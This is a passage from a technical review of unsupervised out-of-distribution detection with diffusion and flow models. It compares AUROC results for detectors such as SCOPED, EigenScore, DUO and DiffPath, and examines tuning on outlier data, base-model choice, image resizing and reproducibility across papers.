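| CelebA | 0.867 | 0.885 (level 1) | 0.280 (level 200) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.460 | 0.768 (level 1) | 0.460 (level 300) |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.872 | 0.469 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, tuning on the wrong outliers is worse than not tuning at all. Level 200 is excellent for detecting SVHN and good for CIFAR-100, but it ranks CelebA's faces as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own images. This problem is specific to CIFAR-10. With SVHN as ID data, level 200 is at least as good as any other level for all three outlier sets, as is level 300 with CelebA as ID data.

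Barkley and colleagues chose their fixed noise levels without using outlier data. They measured how much of the signal in CIFAR-10 images survives at each level and picked level 300, where about 95% remains and the curve begins a roughly straight decline. They paired it with level 1, which preserves fine detail. Someone else could reasonably choose 200 or 400 from the same curve. Averaged over the five light noise levels they tried pairing with each, SCOPED scores 0.835 with level 200, 0.888 with level 300 and 0.875 with level 400.

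The SCOPED paper describes the method as robust to these choices, but it is robust only to the choice of the lighter level, not the heavier one. Across all 25 combinations, the average AUROC ranges from 0.776 to 0.897, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA ranges from 0.285 to 0.940. The published combination has the second-highest average, which suggests that the rule based on the signal curve was either well designed or lucky.

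The definition of the statistic is also a choice. SCOPED multiplies its ratio by +1 or −1, and Barkley and colleagues support this factor partly with AUROCs from the same benchmark. At levels 1 and 300, removing the factor raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 from 0.468 to 0.863 and lowers it for CelebA vs CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602. The overall average falls from 0.892 to 0.870, so keeping the factor looks right on this benchmark. But with CIFAR-10 as ID data, removing it raises the average over the three outlier sets from 0.741 to 0.871.

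### EigenScore's validation set

Shoushtari and colleagues define unsupervised detection as a task in which only unlabelled ID images are available. Yet according to their appendix, the validation set for EigenScore contained 500 ID images and 500 outliers. The test set had 500 different images of each kind, so the accuracy should owe little to settings that happened to suit the test images. But they used the validation set to choose the noise levels and the averaging method separately for each of the 12 pairs.

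With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the noise levels were 100 and 150 against CIFAR-10, 150 and 200 against SVHN, and 450 and 500 against CelebA. No single detector could achieve all three published results, because choosing these levels requires knowing in advance which dataset the outliers will come from.

They also report results with the same five noise levels for every pair, which average 0.834 instead of 0.869. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, which falls from 0.700 to 0.448. The tuned detector uses much heavier noise on this pair than on the other CIFAR-100 pairs, although Shoushtari and colleagues argue that heavy noise hides the signal. Nothing in the CIFAR-100 images would have suggested making an exception for faces. On the other 11 pairs, tuning raises the average only from 0.869 to 0.882.

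The strongest baseline in the paper, DDPM-OOD, averages 0.817. EigenScore beats it by 0.052 with tuned settings and by 0.017 with fixed ones, so tuning accounts for about two thirds of the lead. Shoushtari and colleagues ran the baselines from each method's official code and don't mention tuning them for each pair.

The advantage on near shifts depends much less on tuning. With fixed settings, EigenScore still scores 0.869 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.635 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Both scores are less than 0.02 below its tuned results and well above those of the corrected flows in the same table.

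### DUO with one outlier set

DUO normally selects its layer and noise levels from ID data. To see how much accuracy this loses, Javid and colleagues also selected them using one auxiliary set of outliers. They used CelebA images for the models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and CIFAR-10 images for the model trained on CelebA. The average rose from 0.897 to 0.920. They conclude that better selection could still improve the unsupervised detector considerably.

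The individual results suggest a narrower explanation. In four of the 12 pairs, the test outliers are different images from the auxiliary outliers but come from the same dataset.

| Test outliers | Pairs | DUO, ID data only | DUO, auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the auxiliary dataset | 4 | 0.853 | 0.928 |
| From another dataset | 8 | 0.918 | 0.917 |

The whole gain comes from the four pairs where DUO's auxiliary outliers included examples of the test outliers. CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, for instance, rises from 0.544 to 0.769, while CIFAR-100 vs SVHN falls from 0.839 to 0.817. The auxiliary outliers therefore helped find settings that suit those particular outliers rather than settings that are better in general. This agrees with the SCOPED results, although DUO at least loses almost no accuracy when the outliers change.

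### The base model as a hidden choice

DiffPath and SCOPED use one base model for every ID dataset, so the choice of that model's training data is another setting. Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath with four base models on all 12 pairs. The next table groups their results by the role of CelebA.

| Base model trained on | CelebA not involved (6 pairs) | CelebA as ID data (4 pairs) | CelebA as outliers (2 pairs) | All 12 pairs |
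|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.883 | 0.999 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.723 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.857 | 0.899 | 0.733 | 0.850 |
| SVHN | 0.861 | 0.853 | 0.738 | 0.838 |

The face model's advantage comes almost entirely from pairs that involve faces. Training on CelebA is legitimate when CelebA is the ID dataset, since most generative detectors train on ID data. But when CelebA is the outlier dataset, the base model has trained on the kind of image that the detector is supposed to flag as an outlier.

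The choice of model matters most on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. DiffPath scores 0.897 with the face model, but 0.502 with the ImageNet model and 0.484 with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet model works on larger images, which might affect its result, but the CIFAR-10 model works at the same resolution as the face model. Heng and colleagues acknowledge that the face model does better mainly on pairs with CelebA, and attribute this to its exposure to in-distribution images during training. That can't explain the result on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the face model was exposed to the outliers instead.

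DiffPath's average drops from 0.931 to 0.905 when it uses a separate model trained on each ID dataset. On the eight far pairs also used to test the flow detectors, the average drops from 0.959 to 0.925, even though the results on SVHN improve. DiffPath's near-tie with density of states (DoS) and MSMA, which both train on the ID data, therefore depends on a base model that was trained on the outliers.

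The same caution applies to DiffPath's score of 0.887 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA in the table by Javid and colleagues, where DUO scores 0.544. DiffPath's base model was trained on faces, unlike DUO's.

SCOPED uses the face model from Heng and colleagues. Barkley and colleagues explain that this keeps the comparison fair and that CelebA had given strong results in earlier work. Those results were AUROCs on the same dataset pairs, so the choice of base model depended on outlier data, though the choice of noise levels may not have.

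Barkley and colleagues also accuse Heng and colleagues of sweeping DiffPath's settings on OOD benchmarks. The DiffPath appendix describes a sweep over the number of Gaussians in the density estimate (50 or 100, for example) and the form of their covariance matrices, but it doesn't identify the data or criterion used to choose among these settings. Heng and colleagues could have used the likelihood of held-out ID images, which would be harmless, or the test AUROC, so the appendix neither confirms nor refutes the accusation.

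The evidence is clearer for the base model and the number of steps, because Heng and colleagues publish the test AUROCs for every option. Their headline result uses the best option in each case. The number of steps hardly matters, since choosing it separately for each pair would add only 0.007. The base model matters far more, although their main table also shows the lower ImageNet results.

### The older detectors

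The corrected baselines have similar settings, and outlier data influenced some of those settings too. Ren and colleagues used validation outliers to decide how heavily to damage the background model's training images, so their score of 0.931 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is not a purely unsupervised result. How much this helped is unclear, because the later test with a fixed damage rate also used a different type of model.

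Input complexity requires choosing a compressor and, as with SCOPED, a choice made using one kind of outlier can fail completely on another. JPEG2000 does best with Glow on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but it does no better than chance on FashionMNIST vs MNIST.

Goodier and Campbell applied a likelihood ratio to a diffusion model and reported the best of five noise cut-offs for each pair, chosen by test AUROC. This selection improved their results very little, since a single cut-off at a tenth of the noise levels would have done almost as well on both pairs.

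DoS, the strongest flow detector in the comparison by Heng and colleagues, seems to depend less on outliers than most detectors do. Its check for memorisation needs only ID data, and the main remaining choice is between the kernel density and SVM versions. Heng and colleagues list the SVM version, which does slightly better on the far pairs. That choice favours DoS in the published tie, but by much less than the face model favours DiffPath.

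### Tuning on ID data alone

DUO has the most complete procedure for choosing settings without outliers. It uses copies of ID images, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flipped upside down, as stand-ins for outliers. The procedure has three stages:

1. For each candidate layer, measure how well its sensitivity separates the original images from each type of copy. Average the AUROCs over the four transformations and five noise levels, and keep the layer with the highest average.
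2. For each noise level, divide the standard deviation of the sensitivity on ordinary ID images by its mean. Keep the three levels with the smallest ratios, and weight each by the inverse of its ratio.
3. Set the weight γ of the reconstruction error to the value that best separates the copies from the originals, measured in standard deviations of the combined score.

The second stage is the stability rule. If the three smallest ratios are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, their inverses are 5, 4 and 2.5, and dividing each inverse by their sum gives weights of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22. Smaller ratios get more weight on the idea that an outlier's effect is easier to see where ordinary images vary little. A measurement that never changed would be stable but useless, so the rule only makes sense after the first stage has found a layer that responds to something.

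For the third stage, let Δ_R and Δ_J be the average increases in reconstruction error and sensitivity on the copies, in ID standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the two measurements on ID images. The best weight is

γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_J) / [(1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J)].

For CIFAR-100, Javid and colleagues measured Δ_R = 0.154, Δ_J = 1.265 and ρ = −0.367, which gives γ = 0.32.

How well this weight works depends on how closely the copies resemble the real outliers. Turning a CIFAR-100 image upside down raises its reconstruction error slightly, but SVHN's house numbers have much lower errors than CIFAR-100 images. Including the reconstruction error therefore lowers the AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN from 0.899 to 0.839, though it raises the AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.861 to 0.995. The average over all 12 pairs rises from 0.856 with sensitivity alone to 0.897, so the copies are useful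 overall.

Rotated images would be a poor guide for choosing a layer when the images have no natural orientation. A rotated blood cell is still an ordinary blood cell, so a good detector should not separate it from the original. DUO would then choose a layer based on an irrelevant difference, or more or less at random.

The designers of an ID-only procedure also make choices. Javid and colleagues chose the four transformations and the candidate noise levels, with heavier noise for the larger ImageNet and face images than for the 32×32 datasets. It is hard to know whether benchmark results influenced such choices, and the best check is to test on further outliers without changing anything. They did this with two collections of scenes and with Textures, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data. DUO averaged 0.893 and EigenScore 0.848, so DUO's lead doesn't seem to be specific to the main benchmark.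 DUO also beats the tuned EigenScore on that benchmark, 0.897 to 0.869, without using any outliers.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The rotated copies are in effect an assumption about outliers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no detector can beat chance against every kind of outlier, so every detector needs such an assumption. The proof also covers tuning on ID data, because the rule for choosing settings is part of the detector.

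Suppose a detector can use either of two measurements, u and v, which are independent standard Gaussians on ID images. One kind of outlier raises u by 1 and leaves v unchanged, and another raises v by 1 and leaves u unchanged.

| OOD score | AUROC, outliers that raise u | AUROC, outliers that raise v |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| v | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| u + v | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The ID data look the same if u and v are swapped, so no amount of ID data can determine which measurement to use. Choosing with examples of the first kind of outlier would favour u, and the detector would then miss the second kind entirely. Adding the two measurements avoids missing either kind but loses some accuracy on each. The sum also works only if outliers raise the measurements. Its AUROC would be 0.31 on outliers that lower u or v by 1.

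## Why does the same detector get different scores in different papers?

Density of states (DoS) on Glow scores 0.955 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in the table by Heng and colleagues, but only 0.752 in the table Shoushtari and colleagues published with EigenScore. The best corrected flow does about as well as the best diffusion detectors in the first table, while every flow scores far below them in the second. Javid and colleagues later extended the second table with DUO and other recent detectors. The main results from the extended table are below, with EigenScore at its tuned settings.

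| Test | DoS | Typicality | WAIC | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.504 | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.884 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.752 | 0.714 | 0.760 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.825 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
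| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.777 | 0.648 | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.683 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.520 | 0.464 | 0.530 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.700 | 0.544 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.904 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
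| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.589 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.569 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.808 | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Published average | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.869 | 0.897 |

DoS, typicality and WAIC use Glow, and the other five use diffusion models. Javid and colleagues also list DiffPathV2 (the five-step detector by Abdi and colleagues) at 0.810, GEPC at 0.784 and SCOPED at 0.756. Raw diffusion NLL is near the bottom, at 0.584.

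### Two tables, two rankings

The tables by Heng and colleagues and by Shoushtari and colleagues have nine tests and eight detectors in common.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Heng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Shoushtari and colleagues | Nine tests, Heng and colleagues | Nine tests, Shoushtari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS, Glow | 0.955 | 0.752 | 0.928 | 0.726 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.918 | 0.813 |
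| LMD | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| Typicality, Glow | 0.870 | 0.714 | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| Diffusion NLL | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.652 | 0.618 |
| WAIC, five Glows | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Input complexity, diffusion | 0.921 | 0.540 | 0.459 | 0.613 |

DoS drops from first place in the first table to sixth in the second, and DDPM-OOD rises from fifth to first. Of the 28 pairs of detectors, 10 have a different winner in the two tables. In the first table, DoS, which uses Glow, is slightly ahead of the diffusion detector DiffPath. In the second, the best Glow detector is about 0.06 behind the weakest of three diffusion detectors (DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath). Shoushtari and colleagues also left MSMA out of the second table, though it has the best record of the older diffusion detectors and tied with DoS on the nine tests in the first table.

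A detector can have similar averages in two tables but very different scores on individual dataset pairs. LMD's averages differ by only 0.05, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA is 0.557 in one table and 0.834 in the other. WAIC has the largest gap, scoring 0.139 on CelebA vs SVHN in the first table and 0.793 in the second. DiffPath's score on SVHN vs CelebA falls by almost as much, from 0.979 to 0.328.

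### Fewer measurements than papers

Five of the papers discussed here report DoS results on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but only two teams measured them. Morningstar and colleagues measured the first set, using Glow. Heng and colleagues reprinted those scores, and Barkley and colleagues copied them in turn.

The second line of results starts with Shoushtari and colleagues, who trained new Glow and diffusion models. The table by Javid and colleagues includes the same eight older detectors, and all 96 of their AUROCs match those in the earlier paper to three decimal places. These are almost certainly the same measurements, because both papers test on random samples of 500 images per dataset and a fresh run would have changed most of the numbers. The two papers share an author, Shirin Shoushtari.

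The five results therefore come from only two sources, so three papers reporting 0.955 are no better evidence for that score than one would be. The same applies to 0.752.

### How much could be chance?

A test on 500 ID images and 500 outliers has a sampling error, because another 500 of each would give a slightly different AUROC. For an AUROC of A and n images in each set, a common approximation to the standard error is

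SE² = [A/(2 − A) + 2A²/(1 + A) − 2A²] / n.

DUO scores 0.876 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. With A = 0.876, the three terms in the bracket are 0.779, 0.818 and −1.535, which add up to 0.063. Dividing by 500 gives 0.000125, and the square root is 0.011.

When Javid and colleagues reran EigenScore, it scored 0.880 on the same test. The 0.004 gap is about a third of one standard error, too small to show which detector is better. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, DUO's lead of 0.015 is also smaller than the standard error of 0.017, so it isn't meaningful either. With 10,000 images in each set, the standard error at a score of 0.876 would fall to about 0.0025.

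Averages over many tests are more precise. Javid and colleagues ran DUO with five random seeds, and its 12-test average had a standard deviation of 0.005. DUO's lead of 0.059 over the rerun EigenScore is more than ten times that. However, DUO's averages under different settings ranged from 0.892 to 0.901, and these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. Results with CIFAR-100 as ID data vary most, with a standard deviation of 0.017 for the average of three tests.

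Sampling error is far too small to explain the disagreement between the two lineages. The standard error for DoS on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is about 0.015, but the two results differ by 0.203. The two WAIC results differ by 0.617.

### Different models under the same name

Shoushtari and colleagues trained all their diffusion models with EDM, a widely used recipe that differs from older ones in its noise levels and in how the network receives its input. Heng and colleagues used published models where they could. The "DDPM-OOD" rows in the two tables therefore come from different networks.

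The choice of base model could make a large difference to DiffPath's score. Both lineages use a base model trained on CelebA, but Heng and colleagues trained theirs with 4,000 noise levels on a cosine schedule, while Javid and colleagues report using an EDM model. Heng and colleagues tried four base models and got AUROCs from 0.742 to 0.939 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, so 0.729 is only slightly worse than a poorly suited base model would give.

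The same explanation doesn't work for the 0.328 on SVHN vs CelebA. All four of those base models scored at least 0.961 on this test, and even a network with random weights scored 0.592. DiffPathV2 scored 0.883 with the EDM face model, so the model seems to respond differently to faces and house numbers. The DiffPath code may not work properly with the new model. The path that DiffPath measures changes if the code uses a different noise schedule from the one the network was trained with. Neither paper investigates this in its text.

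Replacing 0.328 with 0.979 on this one test would raise DiffPath's 12-test average from 0.784 to 0.838, the same as EigenScore's in the rerun. It would also put DiffPath ahead of DDPM-OOD, the strongest baseline in the EigenScore paper.

DDPM-OOD's scores differ most between the two tables when SVHN supplies the outliers. Its AUROC is 0.390 in one table and 0.944 in the other with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and 0.636 and 0.992 with CelebA, although both teams cite the official code. House numbers are easy to denoise but don't match the ID data, and which effect is stronger can depend on the network, the noise levels and the measure of distance. Javid and colleagues measured single-pass squared error as one component of DUO, and it scored only 0.148 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. In their separate experiments with ImageNet as ID data, DDPM-OOD scored 0.208 on SVHN. The 0.944 is probably genuine for the model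 that produced it, but it is not a safe estimate for another model.

### One formula, different results

Raw likelihood is the simplest detector to check because it has almost nothing to tune. Seven sets of results are available.

| Measured by | Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.064 | 0.990 | 0.914 |
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | 0.075 | not given | 0.756 |
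| Kamkari and colleagues | Flow | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.391 |
| Kamkari and colleagues | Diffusion | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.360 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.496 |
| Heng and colleagues | Diffusion | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.574 |
| Shoushtari and colleagues | Diffusion | 0.545 | 0.635 | 0.599 |

Between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the first six rows agree closely despite coming from five teams and several types of model. The last row, from Shoushtari and colleagues, shows neither the reversal on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN nor the near-perfect result in the other direction. They used the same public likelihood code as Heng and colleagues, but with models trained under EDM instead of the CIFAR-10 model released with the code. The code may have passed the noise level to the EDM models in a form they weren't trained on. Whatever the cause, this row is not a reliable measurement of how well diffusion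 likelihoods can perform.

Their result for input complexity has the same problem. Correcting the NLL for PNG file size changed none of the 12 AUROCs by more than 0.020, so the file size seems to have had little weight in the score. In Heng and colleagues' version, the compressed size appears to have outweighed the likelihood. Each implementation seems to have nearly ignored one of the two terms, perhaps because of a difference in units, so neither is a fair test of the correction on diffusion models.

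The two DoS results also come from slightly different versions of the detector. Heng and colleagues list the SVM version, while Shoushtari and colleagues fitted kernel densities. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because Morningstar and colleagues had scored 0.973 with kernel densities on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and comparing the two kernel-density results widens the gap to 0.221. The training of Glow is a more likely cause. The EigenScore paper says that its Glow baselines follow those of Morningstar and colleagues but doesn't mention their precautions against memorisation. Memorisation would lower the AUROC by making new ID images look unusual too.

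### Resized faces

Scores also differ because teams crop and shrink images differently, as the last column of the likelihood table shows. Every team uses the same pixels for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but each has to crop or shrink CelebA's larger images. The likelihood's AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA ranges from 0.360 to 0.914, and even the two Glow results differ by 0.158. Likelihood depends strongly on how smooth an image is, and the method of shrinking affects smoothness. The models differ too, but they differ just as much in the first two columns, where most results agree.

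Differences between papers weaken the case for DoS on faces. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.976 or 0.995 for DoS, depending on the version, but Shoushtari and colleagues measured only 0.456. Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.432 with DoS on a flow-matching model. Raw likelihood already scored 0.914 in Morningstar and colleagues' experiments, so their face images may have been unusually easy for a flow to detect.

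On the three far-shift tests that need no resizing (CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, SVHN vs CIFAR-10 and SVHN vs CIFAR-100), results from the two lineages agree better about how DoS compares with DiffPath. The two detectors have similar averages in both tables, though both score lower in the second. DoS averages 0.961 and DiffPath 0.934 in the first table, compared with 0.856 and 0.863 in the second.

Heng and colleagues tested how careless resizing affects DiffPath, using their ImageNet model, which takes 64×64 images. CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged to fit, and interpolating the missing pixels blurs them. CelebA images have to be shrunk, which doesn't blur them in this way, so a detector can separate the two datasets by blur alone. To prevent this, Heng and colleagues shrank the larger images to the size of the smaller ones, then enlarged both sets.

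| Test | Unequal blur | Equal blur |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Average of 12 tests | 0.942 | 0.850 |

Unequal blur made the detector look almost perfect on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, when it was actually at chance. Equalizing the blur didn't change the result for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, because both datasets have the same native size. With unequal blur, the ImageNet model's average would have beaten the 0.931 that Heng and colleagues reported for their face model.

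Barkley and colleagues adopted the equal-blur procedure. Shoushtari and colleagues shrank all their images to 32×32, so none should have this kind of blur. But shrinking can still leave traces, because some software averages neighbouring pixels, which makes images smooth, and some skips pixels, which leaves jagged edges. If the ID images and outliers were shrunk with different software, a detector could pick up on that difference too.

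### Is DiffPath detecting TinyImageNet or its resizing?

DiffPath gets near-perfect scores on TinyImageNet in the near-shift table by Shoushtari and colleagues (0.993 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.995 with CIFAR-100). The resizing experiment suggests that this may be because TinyImageNet images are 64×64 and have to be shrunk to fit a 32×32 model, whereas CIFAR images don't. Neither team has tested this explanation.

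Several observations support this. TinyImageNet contains the same sort of photographs as CIFAR-100, so its content should not be much easier to detect. The two scores are also nearly equal even though the ID datasets differ, as expected if DiffPath were responding to something in the TinyImageNet files themselves. Heng and colleagues, who took care over resizing, report near-shift results that imply a score of only about 0.63 for DiffPath on CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet.

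DiffPath also scores inconsistently on two collections of scenes, iSUN and LSUN. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Javid and colleagues measured 0.911 on iSUN and 0.618 on LSUN. With CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.869 and 0.609. EigenScore's scores on the two collections differed by at most 0.003 in each case. A difference in how the files were prepared would explain DiffPath's results more naturally than a difference between the scenes.

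The inference has weaknesses. The blur in the experiment by Heng and colleagues came from enlarging CIFAR images, which nobody did here. Their lower score came from an ImageNet base model. That model may be worse at this test, or TinyImageNet may resemble its training data, since TinyImageNet's images come from ImageNet. One could settle the question by shrinking TinyImageNet with several methods and checking whether DiffPath's score changes. Another check is to enlarge CIFAR-10 test images to 64×64, shrink them again with the same software as TinyImageNet, and see whether DiffPath flags them.

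### What happened when the DUO team reran its rivals

Javid and colleagues reran EigenScore and SCOPED for their extended table. EigenScore's average fell from 0.869 to 0.838, and about four fifths of the drop comes from CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, which went from 0.700 to 0.427. The average fell mostly because the rerun did not use the settings that Shoushtari and colleagues had tuned for each test. When Shoushtari and colleagues used the same settings for every test, they reported an average of 0.834, and each of those results is within 0.032 of the rerun's. EigenScore therefore reproduces well, although the two papers share an author, which makes the rerun a weaker check than one by outsiders.

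On the nine tests that Barkley and colleagues ran, SCOPED's average falls from 0.892 to 0.803. The overall average of 0.756 is lower because it includes three tests they did not run, which use CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and on which SCOPED averages 0.616.

| Test | SCOPED, Barkley and colleagues | SCOPED, Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.814 | 0.658 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.940 | 0.850 |
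| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.477 | 0.553 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.800 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.932 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.959 | 0.780 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.994 | 0.877 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.962 | 0.881 |

Eight of the nine results are lower, most by several times the sampling error. Javid and colleagues used official code when it was available and otherwise followed the settings in the original papers, but they don't describe the base model or noise levels for SCOPED. Noise levels are easy to get wrong because papers often identify them by step number. SCOPED uses step 300 of the 4,000-step cosine schedule, where the squared weight of the clean image, α_t², is about 0.98. Javid and colleagues number their own noise levels by the standard 1,000-step linear schedule, where α_t² at step 300 is about 0.40. It is unknown whether they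 tested SCOPED at step 300 of the linear schedule, but doing so would have added far more noise than its designers intended.

### Checks from outside the two lineages

Other teams' results for some of the same detectors help show how far each lineage is from typical. The typicality test gives the best comparison because Dauncey and colleagues also ran it on Glow. Its average over the six tests among CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA is 0.884 for Morningstar and colleagues, 0.809 for Dauncey and colleagues, and 0.764 for Shoushtari and colleagues. The outside result is between the two lineages and slightly closer to the lower one. WAIC results vary too widely to show a typical score. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, five teams report 0.143, 0.146, 0.748, 0.760 and 1.000.

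Using the same code doesn't guarantee that two teams will get the same result. The two diffusion NLLs came from the same public code, but they scored 0.091 and 0.545 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Code is available for several of the diffusion detectors. Heng and colleagues have published the code for DiffPath, and Shoushtari and colleagues also list official repositories for DDPM-OOD and LMD. Javid and colleagues include DUO's code in their supplementary material, and Barkley and colleagues promised to release the code for their image experiments.
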